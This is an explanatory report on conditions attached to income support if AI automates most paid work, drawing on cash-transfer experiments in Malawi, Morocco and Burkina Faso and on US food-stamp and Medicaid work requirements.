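# Conditionality and control in income support for a post-labour economy

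## What are conditions on income support, and why would they matter more without paid work?

Income support is money that a state, or occasionally a charity or company, pays people to live on. Every scheme has rules about who gets the money. Many also have rules about what people must do to keep getting it, such as look for work, send their children to school or attend appointments. Social policy researchers call this second kind of rule welfare conditionality, and it is common in both rich and poor countries. If advances in artificial intelligence led to machines doing most paid work, these payments could become the main income of most households, and rules that now apply to a minority would apply to nearly everyone.

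Marta, a former bookkeeper who lives alone and has no wage, could receive $1,500 a month under any of three schemes. In the first, the money goes into her account and nobody asks what she did with the last payment. She can study, sleep late or spend every afternoon protesting outside the ministry that pays her. The second scheme requires 20 hours a week of approved activity, such as a course or shifts at a listed charity. Marta uploads proof, and if she falls short two weeks running, she loses the next payment. The third scheme sets no conditions on her time, but the money is on a card that works only for rent, food, power and medicine. She cannot lend any to her sister, hire a lawyer or save. The bar on saving may matter most, because she would need savings to live on if she ever fell out with whoever pays her.

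The first scheme would be a universal basic income (UBI) if everyone got it. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) defines a UBI as a regular, unconditional transfer to all members of a society. If only people with low incomes or few savings qualified, the scheme would be means-tested and no longer universal, but it would still be an unconditional cash transfer because Marta's conduct would not affect it. The second scheme is a form of workfare, in which support goes only to people who work, look for work or do an approved activity. If the required conduct concerns children's schooling or health checks, the scheme is usually called a conditional cash transfer.

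The terms "dividend" and "public wealth fund" describe where the money comes from. A dividend is a share of the returns on an asset, and a public wealth fund is a state-owned investment fund that can pay a dividend to citizens. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* mentions a variant of UBI in which a fund buys stakes in AI companies and spreads the returns across the population. A dividend may or may not have conditions, so the money on Marta's card could be a dividend.

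### How close is a post-labour economy?

A post-labour economy is a hypothetical economy in which AI and robots do nearly all paid work more cheaply than people, so wages no longer support most households. According to *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026), many AI researchers argue that systems able to do most cognitive tasks could replace human labour quickly, especially in combination with robotics. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI, who predicts that the price of labour "will fall toward zero", and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who thinks people will stay useful alongside the machines for a while but not in the long run. Both men have suggested payments to citizens as part of the answer. In *Thoughts on AI's Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026* (2026), however, the labour-market analyst Guy Berger is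 reasonably confident that AI will cause painful disruption within and between jobs, but not mass unemployment as severe as the slump of 2009–13 and longer lasting.

By late 2026 AI had come part of the way towards replacing paid work. The research group Epoch AI tested leading models on tasks from its own staff's work. The best two met 65% of the marking criteria, but a manager would still have rejected or sent back every task (Hong, Burnham and Bye, *We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026). Newer models also fell short of the employee standard (Hong, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). Progress is quick, though. *Remote Labor Index* (2025) found that the best AI agent completed under 3% of 240 real freelance projects to a standard a client would accept. By July 2026 the figure was 16.1%, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 (*AI打工大排行*, 2026). Robots are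 improving too, though most tasks on real robots remain unsolved (Playground, *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating*, 2026).

US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, down from 4.5% a year earlier, according to *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027* (Carbonaro, 2026). Any effect of AI seems to be on hiring. *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026) finds that unemployment has risen more in occupations exposed to AI, because people there take longer to find a new job, not because they lose jobs faster. Even this is partly disputed, since *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no jump in graduate unemployment in summer 2026. So evidence about conditions on income support can only come from societies where most adults can still earn.

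### Four kinds of rule

Watts, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2014), in *Welfare Sanctions and Conditionality in the UK*, sort benefit rules into conditions of category (belonging to a group, such as disabled people), circumstance (such as passing a means test) and conduct. This report calls the first two eligibility rules, because they concern what a person is or has, and calls conditions of conduct behavioural conditions. Neither term covers the card in Marta's third scheme or an official wanting to know how she voted, so two more kinds of condition are needed.

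| Kind of rule | What the payment depends on | Example | What the payer has to find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligibility rule | What the recipient is or has | Over 18, resident, income below a limit | Identity, address, perhaps income |
| Behavioural condition | What the recipient does | Attend a course, apply for jobs | How the recipient spends the week |
| Restriction on spending | What the money buys | Rent, food and medicine only | Every purchase |
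| Demand for political loyalty | Whom the recipient supports | Vote for the governing party | Votes, opinions, company kept |

As the last column shows, a payer who applies only eligibility rules needs to know almost nothing about Marta's life. Each of the other kinds of condition requires the payer to keep collecting information about her, and the payer can then use that information for other purposes. The most extreme case is social scoring, in which an authority rates people by their conduct and uses the rating to grant or deny them things in unrelated areas of life.

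Loyalty demands also differ from the other three kinds of condition because a statute would rarely spell them out. They usually take the form of clientelism, the exchange of benefits for votes or political support under threat of withdrawal, and they can be imposed through the other three kinds. An official who judges whether Marta's proof of activity is good enough could be more generous to the party's friends. The more judgement a rule requires, the more room there is for this. Watts and colleagues note concern about how much discretion British frontline staff had over sanctions, which is a separate issue from political misuse.

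In practice these kinds of condition overlap. Under a residence rule, Marta qualifies if she lives in the country, but governments also decide who may live there and can make that depend on work. Around 2014 Britain applied a minimum earnings threshold and a "genuine prospect of work" test to newly arrived jobseekers from other European countries, and Watts and colleagues describe permanent residence as increasingly dependent on proof of economic self-sufficiency. *Work-related conditionality and the access to social benefits* traces such conditions through both residence rights and benefits. A payment "for all residents" can therefore have a work requirement that appears in immigration law and not in the benefit rules.

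If an application form only establishes that a claimant is alive and lives where she says, it serves an eligibility rule. Calling it a behavioural condition because filing a form is an act seems too strict. The British government's 2014 plan for new jobseekers went well beyond proof of eligibility by requiring them to prepare a CV, set up an email address and register on a government jobs website before they could claim. The distinction makes little practical difference to someone who cannot read well or has no computer, since either kind of paperwork can stop them getting the money.

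A rule that stops payments to people in prison is the hardest case to classify. It can be defended as a rule about circumstances, because the state already houses and feeds prisoners. It can also be seen as a penalty, which would make obeying the law a condition of everybody's income. Need is a plausible reason for the rule if payment resumes on the day of release, but it can't explain a suspension that continues for years afterwards. Much also depends on what the law forbids. Where people can be jailed for an unlicensed protest, a neutral-sounding prison rule also makes income conditional on political loyalty.

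A rough way to classify such cases is to ask what would have to change for Marta to get her money back. If it is her age or bank balance, the rule is about eligibility, but if it is her conduct, the rule is behavioural, regardless of its label in the statute.

### How a condition works

Any behavioural condition has three parts: a requirement, a way of checking that it is met, and a sanction, which cuts, suspends or ends the payment (Watts-Cobbe and Fitzpatrick, 2023, *Advancing Value Pluralist Approaches to Social Policy Controversies*). Each part varies widely. South Korea has required two job-search activities a month, while stricter schemes require 35 hours of searching a week. Checks can go as far as compulsory daily visits from a support worker. In Sweden a first failure brings a warning and the next costs five days' benefit, whereas parts of the United States can permanently end a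 whole family's payments. The word "conditional" covers all of these arrangements, which is one reason why people who argue about conditionality are often arguing about different things.

Each part can also fail on its own. Marta could do her 20 hours and still lose the payment because the upload failed or the charity forgot to confirm her shift. Watts-Cobbe and Fitzpatrick therefore ask whether the recipients of any scheme understand what it demands, have the means to do it, and can prove that they did.

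Conditions affect people before anyone loses money. In *The Impacts of Benefit Sanctions*, a review of 94 quantitative studies, Pattaro, Bailey and colleagues (2022) distinguish four effects, following earlier research. The take-up effect occurs when eligible people read the rules and never apply. Among those who do apply, the general threat of a sanction leads people to comply, for example by attending a course they think is useless. In systems that issue formal warnings, a warning shows them that the threat is real. The imposition effect comes last, when their income falls.

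Most of the studies in the review measure that fourth effect, largely because records show who was sanctioned but not who decided against applying. A low sanction rate could therefore mean that a scheme is lenient, or that it frightens people so much that it rarely needs to cut anyone off.

The threat of losing benefits is more serious for people who have little else to live on. Pattaro and colleagues explain that in several European countries, someone who loses unemployment insurance can fall back on a second, lower tier of social assistance. Britain, Australia and the United States have only one tier, so a sanction can leave a person with no other cash income. The economic theory behind sanctions also assumes that people can find a job. A sanction is supposed to make claiming less attractive, so that people search harder and accept lower wages. If there were no jobs, sanctions could not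 move people into work, but they would still reduce their income.

### What changes when wages disappear

A post-labour economy therefore raises the questions of whether payments would come with conditions on behaviour and how such conditions would affect people with no other income.

The central worry is that recipients would lose the power to refuse conditions. Economists use the word fallback for what a person would have without an agreement. When Marta earned $2,500 a month as a bookkeeper, she could have rejected the activity rules as insulting and done without the extra $1,500. With no wage and no prospect of one, she has reason to accept almost any terms that are better than destitution. The payer is under no similar pressure, because it does not need her work. Gene Sperling, a former White House economic adviser, makes the converse point when he argues for full employment over cash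 payments, saying that tight job markets "give workers options" (quoted in Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). The legal scholar Amir Paz-Fuchs, whom Watts-Cobbe and Fitzpatrick cite, has long objected to treating welfare as a contract, because the comparison assumes that citizen and state bargain as equals. People too ill to work are already in much the same position as Marta, and a post-labour economy would put most adults there too.

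Defenders of conditions can reply that the payer may want what is good for Marta and may sometimes be right about what that is. The American political theorist Lawrence Mead describes claimants as "dutiful but defeated": they share society's values but need "help and hassle" to act on them. After a year with no reason to get up, Marta might be glad of a course she would never have chosen. Conditions can also protect people other than the claimant, such as children who attend school because a transfer requires it. Conditions may also help win public consent. Watts-Cobbe and Fitzpatrick observe that the idea that people who receive should give something in return has strong appeal across cultures and political camps. Policy Exchange, a think tank that favours tighter rules, argues in *Something for Nothing* (2011) that lax rules are unfair to low-paid families whose taxes fund the benefits.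 If voters would support a generous payment with conditions but reject one without them, insisting on the unconditional version could leave Marta with nothing.

Neither position would apply unchanged in a post-labour economy. The complaint on behalf of low-paid taxpayers would be much weaker if few people earned wages and the owners of machines provided the money, although a sense that everyone should contribute could well outlast paid work. The standard requirement to look for a job would become pointless. Watts-Cobbe and Fitzpatrick insist that a condition must address the real cause of the problem, and critics already say that job-search rules treat a shortage of work as a lack of effort. A payer who still wanted conditions would have to require something else, such as study, care for relatives, healthy living or a clean record. A claimant can get free of job-search rules by finding a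 good enough job, but Marta could meet a requirement to live well every month for forty years and still be subject to it.

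## Do conditions on cash transfers change what families do?

Conditional cash transfers are the most thoroughly tested kind of behavioural condition. More than 50 countries run them, as García and Saavedra report in *Educational Impacts and Cost-Effectiveness of Conditional Cash Transfer Programs in Developing Countries* (2017). In a few places, researchers have given some families payments conditional on schooling or health checks and given others similar payments without a condition, so they can separate the effect of the condition from the effect of the money.

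### What a condition adds to the money

Money changes behaviour even without a condition. With an extra $10 a month, a family may send a daughter to school because it can now buy her uniform or manage without her earnings. Economists call this an income effect. A condition adds a price effect, because the family loses the payment if she doesn't attend. García and Saavedra point out that the price effect doesn't apply to families whose children would attend anyway.

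A hypothetical programme offers $10 a month to each of 100 families. Once they have the money, 80 would send their child to school even if not required to. Another 8 would keep their child at home, but only because school costs them a little, perhaps $6 a month in lost help on the farm. The last 12 face a bigger obstacle, such as a sick parent who needs the child's care, and would give up the $10 rather than comply. Adding a condition therefore raises attendance from 80 children to 88 and cuts the programme's monthly payments from $1,000 to $880.

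The condition changes a family's behaviour only if *c*, the monthly cost of complying as the family sees it, is between zero and *T*, the payment. Families with a *c* below zero would have complied anyway, and those with a *c* above *T* lose the money.

Each of the 8 families in the middle would have preferred to take the money and keep the child at home. By their own judgment, they are worse off than with an unconditional $10, though better off than with nothing. So anyone who defends the condition needs a reason to overrule them, such as a benefit to the child that the parents are ignoring. That benefit also has to outweigh the harm to the 12 families who lose their payment, who may well be the ones in most trouble.

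On this reasoning, a bigger payment should change what more families do. Yet García and Saavedra, who pooled 94 studies of 47 programmes, found no link between the size of the payment and its effect on schooling. Perhaps most of the families that a payment can influence respond to a small sum, while the rest face obstacles that no realistic payment would remove. But these programmes pay far less than a full income. *Turning a Shove into a Nudge?* (Benhassine, Devoto and colleagues, 2015) reports that payments are typically worth between 6% and 27% of a household's consumption. If the payment were all that a family had, *T* would exceed almost any cost of complying. Nearly every family able to meet the condition would do so, and any family unable to meet it would be destitute.

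### The Malawi experiment

In the clearest test, *Cash or Condition?*, Baird, McIntosh and Özler (2011) compared conditional and unconditional payments in Zomba, a poor and largely rural district of Malawi, over the 2008 and 2009 school years. They picked 88 of 176 census areas, each with about 250 households, at random as a control group. They offered schoolgirls payments that depended on attendance in 46 of the other areas, payments without that condition in 27, and nothing in the last 15, which they used to study spillovers. The comparison covered 2,284 girls and young women aged 13 to 22, all unmarried and in school at the start: 1,495 in the control group, 506 in the conditional group and 283 in the unconditional group.

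Parents received between $4 and $10 a month, and the researchers set the amount at random for each area. Each girl also received $1 to $5 of her own, which she drew in a public lottery. The average household got $10 a month for ten months of the year, close to a tenth of average household consumption in Malawi. In the conditional group, a girl who attended less than 80% of school days in one month lost the next month's payment, but her payments resumed if she came back. Girls in the unconditional group only had to collect the money in person. The programme also paid secondary school fees for the conditional group and gave the unconditional group an equivalent sum in cash.

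Both kinds of payment reduced dropout, but the unconditional payments reduced it only 43% as much as the conditional ones. Teachers' reports showed this difference, whereas the unconditional payments appeared to work better when the researchers asked the girls. The two sources disagreed because some girls overstated their enrolment, and the rate differed between groups. Attendance registers showed that 17% of the girls in the control group who said they were enrolled in one term of 2009 had not attended at all that term. Girls in the unconditional group overstated their enrolment just as often, while those in the conditional group, whose attendance was already being checked, did so less than half as often.

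Enrolled girls in the conditional group also attended about ten more days in 2009 than enrolled girls in the control group. The conditional group as a whole scored higher than the control group in English, mathematics and a reasoning test, by 0.14 standard deviations in English. The unconditional group made no detectable gains. The evidence that the condition itself improved learning is weaker than this suggests, because the two paid groups' scores differed significantly only in English, and only at the 90% confidence level.

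The results for marriage and pregnancy were the reverse. By early 2010, 18% of the control group had married. The unconditional payments lowered that figure by 7.9 percentage points, or 44%, and the share who had ever been pregnant by 6.7 points, or 27%. The conditional payments had no detectable effect on either. Almost all the difference came from girls who had left school. About half of the dropouts in the control and conditional groups were married, roughly twice the rate among dropouts in the unconditional group. Girls in the conditional group lost their payments when they left school, just as marriage was becoming the obvious way to support themselves, while girls in the unconditional group kept theirs.

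The split in Zomba was harsher than the 80, 8 and 12 in the example. Baird and colleagues estimate that, just after the payments ended, 61% of girls would have been in school under either scheme, 8% only with the condition, and 31% under neither. About four girls therefore stood to lose the money for every girl the condition kept in school. The conditional scheme still raised enrolment much more cheaply, as a total of $5 a month with the condition achieved as much as paying parents more than $10 without it. The programme also paid out about a fifth less per girl in the conditional group, but it saved that money by not paying the girls most likely to marry early.

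*Cash and change* (Reimão 2019) reanalysed the household surveys and again found that the unconditional payments reduced marriage and pregnancy while the conditional ones did not. The girls' own reports again showed higher enrolment with the unconditional payments. The survey files contained no teachers' reports, registers or test scores, so for results based on those, Reimão could only rerun the original team's code on the data they had cleaned, which is a much weaker check.

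The original team followed up in 2012, more than two years after the last payment. *When the Money Runs out* (Baird, McIntosh and Özler, 2017) reports a burst of marriages and births in the unconditional group soon after the money stopped. By the follow-up, the group's lower rates of marriage, pregnancy and HIV infection had disappeared. The women who had married had husbands with lower scores on a reasoning test, possibly because the women had delayed marriage without gaining extra schooling, in a place where men may prefer younger brides. One lasting benefit was that children born to these women during the programme were taller for their age. In the conditional group, girls who had been in school at the start showed no lasting effects, good or bad.

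Lasting gains did appear among girls who had dropped out before the programme began. Many went back to school, and by 2012 the girls in this group had completed about 0.6 more years of schooling than similar girls in the control areas and were 10.7 percentage points less likely to have married. But every offer made to this group was conditional, so nobody knows how much of the gain came from the condition and how much from the cash. The extra schooling did not bring higher earnings, better health or more say over their lives, in a district where only 6% of adults had a formal income in 2008.

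The unconditional payments protected the girls against early marriage for as long as they received them. The follow-up measured what happened when the payments stopped, while a basic income would be meant to continue for life. The follow-up therefore does not prove that unconditional money achieves nothing lasting.

### Rules on paper and rules with penalties

Malawi's programme enforced its condition strictly, but most programmes do not. *Conditional, unconditional and everything in between* (Baird, Ferreira and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 35 studies of cash transfers and schooling. It first divided the programmes into conditional and unconditional. In preliminary figures published on a World Bank blog, the odds of enrolment improved by 41% with conditional programmes and 23% with unconditional ones, a gap that could have been due to chance.

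Programmes under each of the two labels varied a lot. Ecuador's government, for example, announced a schooling condition but never monitored it. So the reviewers scored every programme on a seven-step scale of strictness and then compared three broad groups. The last column of the table converts the odds into the share of children in school, assuming 75% would attend without a programme.

| Treatment of schooling | Examples | Improvement in odds of enrolment | Share in school, starting from 75% |
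|---|---|---|---|
| No condition | South Africa's Child Support Grant; Malawi's unconditional payments | 18% | 78% |
| Condition with little or no enforcement | Ecuador's BDH; Brazil's Bolsa Família; Mexico's PROGRESA | 25% | 79% |
| Condition monitored and enforced | Cambodia's school scholarships; Malawi's conditional payments | 60% | 83% |

A condition that nobody enforces seems to add very little. If so, a government cannot get the extra enrolment while quietly sparing families who fail to comply, because the gain depends on the threat of a penalty. However, the comparison is between programmes in different countries, and strict programmes may differ from lax ones in other ways. The reviewers checked several of these, including payment size and prior enrolment, and the pattern held. They also admit that it would have been better to devise the scale before starting the analysis. Effects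 on test scores were small at best, however strict the programme.

### A message instead of a penalty

An experiment in Morocco suggests that a government can sometimes get most of the benefit of conditions without threatening to withhold payments. The education ministry wanted to stop rural children leaving primary school, and Benhassine and colleagues helped it test a programme called Tayssir in 318 school districts, 59 of which were a control group. Families received about $8 to $13 a month per child, which came to around 5% of the average household's consumption. In some districts, a child who missed school more than four times in a month lost that month's money. In others, attendance didn't affect the payment, but parents had to sign up with the headmaster at the school, and the flyers showed children at their desks. The researchers call this version a labelled cash transfer.

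After two years, 74% of children in the control group were attending school. The labelled payment raised attendance by 7.4 percentage points when it went to fathers. Attendance was about two points lower in districts that added the condition than in those that used only the label, and the gap was largest among children who had already dropped out. Perhaps parents who doubted that such a child could attend regularly saw less reason to try.

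A serious limitation is that few parents understood the rules. At the end of the first year, about half of parents thought payment depended on attendance, whether or not their district had that condition. By the end of the second year, most parents in both kinds of district thought it did not. Enrolled children rarely missed school, so few families had lost money and learned about the condition that way. The Moroccan results therefore can't rule out that a well-understood condition would have done better. They do show that a small payment with a clear message can work on its own. Parents in every version of the programme came to believe that education paid more than they had thought, apparently because they took the government's interest as a sign that education mattered.

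In Burkina Faso, the condition helped only some children. Akresh, de Walque and Kazianga, in *Cash Transfers and Child Schooling*, found that conditional and unconditional payments raised enrolment about equally among children parents already tended to favour, such as boys, older children and those with more ability. For girls, younger children and less able children, conditional payments worked significantly better. On a World Bank blog, they suggest that this may be compatible with the results from Zomba, Malawi. Adolescent girls there were often close to leaving school, so a condition had plenty of scope to change their behaviour.

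The findings from Burkina Faso and Morocco are harder to reconcile. In Burkina Faso the condition had the largest benefit for the children least likely to attend school, whereas in Morocco such children did worse with the condition than without it. Parents' understanding of the rules might explain the difference, but Benhassine and colleagues note that the Burkina Faso study did not report how well parents understood them. Akresh, de Walque and Kazianga found in *Alternative Cash Transfer Delivery Mechanisms* that the same Burkinabé programme increased young children's preventive check-ups when payment depended on them, but not when the money was unconditional. Families that see no need for check-ups may not seek more of them when their income rises.

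### What people do with unconditional money

In *Unconditional Cash Transfers*, Crosta, Karlan and colleagues (2024) pooled 115 studies of 72 randomised programmes in low- and middle-income countries. Recipients ate better, owned more and earned more, and their children were taller for their age and more likely to be in school. These results give little support to a common argument for conditions, that people would otherwise waste the money or stop making an effort. An earlier review they cite found that cash transfers mostly reduced spending on "temptation goods", such as alcohol and tobacco, or left it unchanged.

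The share of recipients in work also rose, by 3.4 percentage points at the median total payment. Recipients tended to leave wage jobs for self-employment, mostly outside farming, which suggests that many had lacked the money to start a small business. The rise in employment may not carry over to rich countries. In the OpenResearch trial in Texas and Illinois, 1,000 people on low incomes received $1,000 a month for three years and worked roughly one to two hours a week less than a comparison group that received $50 a month.

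In a post-labour economy, neither result would matter much for output, since machines would be doing the work. The gain in earnings seen in poorer countries might also disappear if a recipient's new sewing business had to compete with an automated factory. The findings on consumption and well-being are more relevant. Among people still receiving payments, Crosta and colleagues found that consumption rose by more after 18 months than before, and that psychological well-being improved. They found no clear effect on well-being once payments had ended, or among people who had received a single lump sum.

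They also looked at programmes that presented the money as being for children, through a name such as "Child Grant" or voluntary information sessions. Compared with families in programmes without such a message, these families had larger gains in food consumption, but their children were no more likely to be in school. This is evidence against generalising from Morocco's result. Having to register at the school with the headmaster, as families did in Morocco, is a much stronger signal than a name and may explain the result there.

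### Reasons for conditions when schooling brings no wage

Poverty alone does not justify a condition. If parents want to educate a child and can't borrow the money, unconditional cash solves the problem. Baird and colleagues argue that anyone who prefers a condition must identify another problem, such as parents lacking information, giving too little weight to the future, or overlooking benefits to other people. Parents may also put their own interests ahead of the child's. Some of these arguments would hold up better than others if schooling stopped leading to wages.

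The usual argument from missing information is that parents underestimate what an education will earn. It would lose most of its force in a post-labour economy, where a mother who said that school would not get her son a job would be right. She could still be told about other benefits, such as being able to read a contract or follow an argument about who should govern, and the experience in Morocco suggests trying a clear message before a penalty. Zomba is partly comparable, since the girls who went back to school there lived in a place with hardly any formal jobs. They married later and had fewer children, but earned no more. Whether those results justify requiring the extra schooling depends on how much one values schooling apart from income.

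The argument from children's interests holds up better. A six-year-old cannot bargain with her parents, whatever the state of the labour market, and in Burkina Faso the condition most helped the children in whom parents were least inclined to invest. But Baird and colleagues looked for a conflict of interest between girls and their parents over schooling in Malawi and found no evidence of one. Automation would also weaken one of the main motives for keeping a child at home, because the child's labour would be worth very little to the family. In the terms of the example, *c* would fall, and some of the 8 families that comply only because of the condition would join the 80 that comply without it. The condition would then change the behaviour of fewer families, while those with the most serious obstacles would still lose their payments.

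Withholding a payment would also hurt the child. When the payment is a tenth of a household's consumption, losing it is a setback, but when it is the household's whole income, a child who misses school goes hungry. A government could encourage attendance without this harm by guaranteeing a basic amount and paying a bonus on top, since a $10 bonus gives a family the same reason to comply as the threat of losing $10.

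Benefits to other people that don't depend on employment would remain. Vaccination would still protect neighbours, and a democracy would still benefit from voters who can read. The claim that educated workers make everyone else more productive would no longer apply. The remaining benefits would justify a few specific requirements, each with an identifiable, measurable benefit, but not a general duty to spend one's time well.

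Little of this applies to Marta, the former bookkeeper who lives alone. No child's interests are at stake, and it is hard to see who else gains if she attends a course. The best argument for requiring it would be that she gives too little weight to her own future and would later be glad she had been made to go. But the payer could address that by letting her sign up for the requirement voluntarily and leave it if it did her no good. The trials are also a poor guide to her situation because they tested conditions on schooling and children's health. Most of the evidence about conditions on adults' own conduct comes from work requirements.

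## Do work requirements and sanctions put people into work?

Governments give two main reasons for attaching work rules to benefits. The threat of losing money may push claimants to look harder for a job, and the effort of complying may put off people who could manage without help. Economists have a theory for each, and the theories differ on who leaves the benefit rolls and what happens to them afterwards.

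### Job search and screening

In job-search theory, an unemployed person compares each job offer with the value of staying on benefit. Her chance of starting work in a given month is roughly the number of offers she can expect multiplied by the share she would accept. When firms still hired bookkeepers, Marta might have received an offer every five months and accepted half of them, giving her a monthly chance of 10% (0.2 × 0.5). If the threat of a sanction doubled her applications and offers, and made her accept three-quarters of those offers, her chance would rise to 30% (0.4 × 0.75). The theory also predicts that she would take some jobs she would have turned down without the threat.

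Work requirements and sanctions can't put people into work without vacancies. If there are only a few, a claimant who applies for more jobs under threat of a sanction may take one that another applicant would have got, leaving the number of unemployed people unchanged.

Screening theory goes back to a 1992 paper by the economists Timothy Besley and Stephen Coate. A government often cannot see what a claimant could earn, but a work test can reveal it, because people who could earn more give up more for each hour of compulsory activity. Suppose a programme pays $500 a month for 80 hours of approved work. Someone who could earn $15 an hour elsewhere would lose $1,200 by joining and so stays away, while someone who can only find odd jobs at $3 an hour would lose $240 and so signs up. In general, people apply only if the benefit is greater than *w* × *h*, where *w* is their potential hourly wage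 and *h* is the hours required.

On this theory, the work doesn't have to be useful or lead to a job, since its purpose is to keep the wrong people out. The claimants who leave should be better off than those who stay. This assumes that people who stay away have jobs to go to, and that claimants differ much more in what they can earn than in how easily they can comply. The second assumption has proved weaker.

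### Food stamps in Virginia

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), also known as food stamps, gives low-income Americans money each month on a card that works only for food. For years, adults aged 18 to 49 with no disability and no child at home could get benefits for only three months in any three years unless they spent at least 80 hours a month in work, training or approved community service. Virginia stopped applying this rule in 2009, during the recession, and brought it back in October 2013.

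*Employed in a SNAP?* (Gray, Leive and colleagues, 2021) used a regression discontinuity design, comparing people just under 50, who were subject to the rule, with people just over 50, who were not. The two groups are alike in most ways, so any sudden jump at that age in the share receiving food stamps is probably due to the rule. The researchers measured results 18 months after the rule returned and left out anyone who had turned 50 in the meantime. They found no jump when they repeated the comparison for a period when Virginia had no such rule.

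The requirement cut the number of food stamp recipients just under age 50 by 53%. Among those already enrolled in September 2013, it raised the share who had left by March 2015 from 37% to 60%. Deterring new applicants seems to have accounted for about 15% of the total fall. A household that lost its food stamps without finding more work typically lost $189 a month, about two-thirds of its gross income.

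Gray and colleagues matched the benefit records to the state's wage records and found no effect on employment. Their margin of error rules out an average gain of more than 3.5 percentage points. Even a gain of that size would mean that nearly seven people left food stamps for each person who found work. Some of their estimates, however, suggest higher earnings near an eligibility threshold. Because wage records miss the self-employed, the team also looked at income that recipients had reported to the benefit office, and again found no effect. That check would have missed people who had left the programme to work for cash.

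A shortage of jobs is not an obvious explanation. Virginia's unemployment rate was in the second-lowest quarter of states, and the main analysis excluded 23 counties, out of 133, that were exempt because of high unemployment.

The evidence did not support screening theory either. The table shows what share of the people who would otherwise have stayed on food stamps left because of the requirement.

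| Group | Left because of the requirement | Comparison group | Left because of the requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homeless | 56% | Not homeless | 36% |
| No earned income | 41% | Some earned income | 27% |
| No past report of disability | 48% | Past report of disability | 12% |
| Men | 45% | Women | 33% |

The test removed homeless people at a much higher rate than others, although they were presumably among those who needed food most. Some recipients with no recorded earnings may have had undeclared jobs, in which case the rule removed people it was meant to remove, but this explains less convincingly why homeless people left so often. The low figure for people with a history of disability is more encouraging. Many of them could probably claim an exemption, so exemptions can work when the state already has a record of the problem.

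The new rule also made recipients prove their eligibility more often, so the extra checks might have driven people out. To test this, Gray and colleagues looked at people who faced the same number of checks whether they were over or under 50. In this group, the requirement reduced the share still on the programme by 24.8 percentage points, close to the main estimate of 23.4. They conclude that most people who lost food stamps did so because they did not meet the requirement, and that the more frequent checks made little difference.

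Other studies of the same age limit have found smaller effects. Gray and colleagues cite three, based on a large national survey, in which the requirement reduced participation by 10% to 15%. One found that employment rose by 1.5% to 1.8%, another found an effect on hours but not on employment, and the third found no significant effect on work. Surveys undercount people on food stamps and include many who would never have claimed them, which tends to shrink the estimates. Still, a small rise in employment is compatible with the Virginia results.

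### Health cover in Arkansas and Nebraska

Medicaid is the American public health insurance programme for people with low incomes or disabilities. In June 2018 Arkansas began to require some adults on Medicaid to report 80 hours a month of work or similar activity. Anyone who failed to do so in three months of the year lost cover until the next year. About 18,000 people had lost cover by the end of 2018, and a federal judge stopped the scheme in March 2019.

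In a 2019 study in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Benjamin Sommers and colleagues surveyed about 6,000 people on low incomes in Arkansas and three comparison states. Among Arkansans aged 30 to 49, the group subject to the state's Medicaid work requirement, the share without insurance rose from 10.5% to 14.5%, and employment did not rise relative to the comparison groups. More than 95% of the people covered by the requirement either already met it or should have been exempt, and about a third had heard nothing about it. A 2020 follow-up again found no gain in employment, and half of those who had lost Medicaid reported serious trouble with medical debt.

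So the requirement could raise employment very little in Arkansas. If nearly everyone already complies, a requirement can change the behaviour of only a few people, while everyone else has to prove that they already comply. In Virginia, by contrast, only 17% of the people subject to the rule had a job in the wage records when the rule returned.

Congress nevertheless made the policy national in a law that President Trump signed in July 2025. The law requires 44 states (counting the District of Columbia) to impose work requirements from 1 January 2027, according to KFF's *Tracking Implementation of the 2025 Reconciliation Law*. It mainly affects adults who got Medicaid when their states extended it to people slightly above the poverty line. CMS, the federal agency in charge of Medicaid, says that people aged 19 to 64 can comply with 80 hours a month of work, community service or a work programme,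 or by studying at least half-time. They can also comply by earning $580 a month, which is what 80 hours would pay at the federal minimum wage of $7.25.

WNYC's *In Nebraska, Americans begin to lose Medicaid under Trump's work rules* reports that supporters say Medicaid's work requirement will move people out of poverty and save the federal government $325 billion over ten years. These aims partly conflict. If everyone complied and stayed on Medicaid, the government would pay for the same care as before, plus the cost of checking compliance. It saves money only when people leave, whether because they got a job with insurance or because they failed to send in a form.

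The Washington Times (2026) reports that CMS expects 2.3 million people to lose Medicaid in 2027 and more than 3 million a year after that. It also reports that the Urban Institute, a research organisation, expects between 4.9 million and 10.1 million to lose it in 2028. The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of legislation for Congress, expects 5.3 million more people to be uninsured by 2034, according to Fortune's *Nebraska rushed Medicaid work rules* (2026).

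Nebraska started eight months early, applying the rule to new applicants from 1 May 2026 and to existing members as their renewals came due from the end of July. About 70,000 people are subject to it. By the end of August the state had denied 557 applications and ended cover for 533 members because of the requirement, according to *MEDICAID Expansion Work Requirements* by the advocacy group Nebraska Appleseed. The requirement may have kept out more applicants than this. Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Nebraska Releases First Data on Medicaid Work Reporting Requirement* (2026) reports that another 4,434 applicants failed to enrol for "any other reason", a category the state has not explained.

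Of the existing members who lost cover, 92% had not supplied information the state asked for. The Georgetown centre blames red tape for the Nebraska results, as does Galewitz (2026) in *It’s the Paperwork, Not the Work, Causing Enrollees To Lose Medicaid*. But the 92% could include both people with no job or exemption, who had little reason to return the form, and full-time workers who never opened the letter, so the figure does not by itself show that red tape was the cause. The Arkansas survey is better evidence about paperwork because respondents reported what they did all week.

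The Nebraska data show that keeping cover depends heavily on whether the state already holds the proof. Among the 2,449 people who kept their cover because of work or another qualifying activity, 97% met the income threshold, which a state can often confirm from its own wage data. Few qualified by documenting volunteering or study. Of everyone who kept their cover, 61% were exempt from showing any activity, mainly because they were parents or medically frail.

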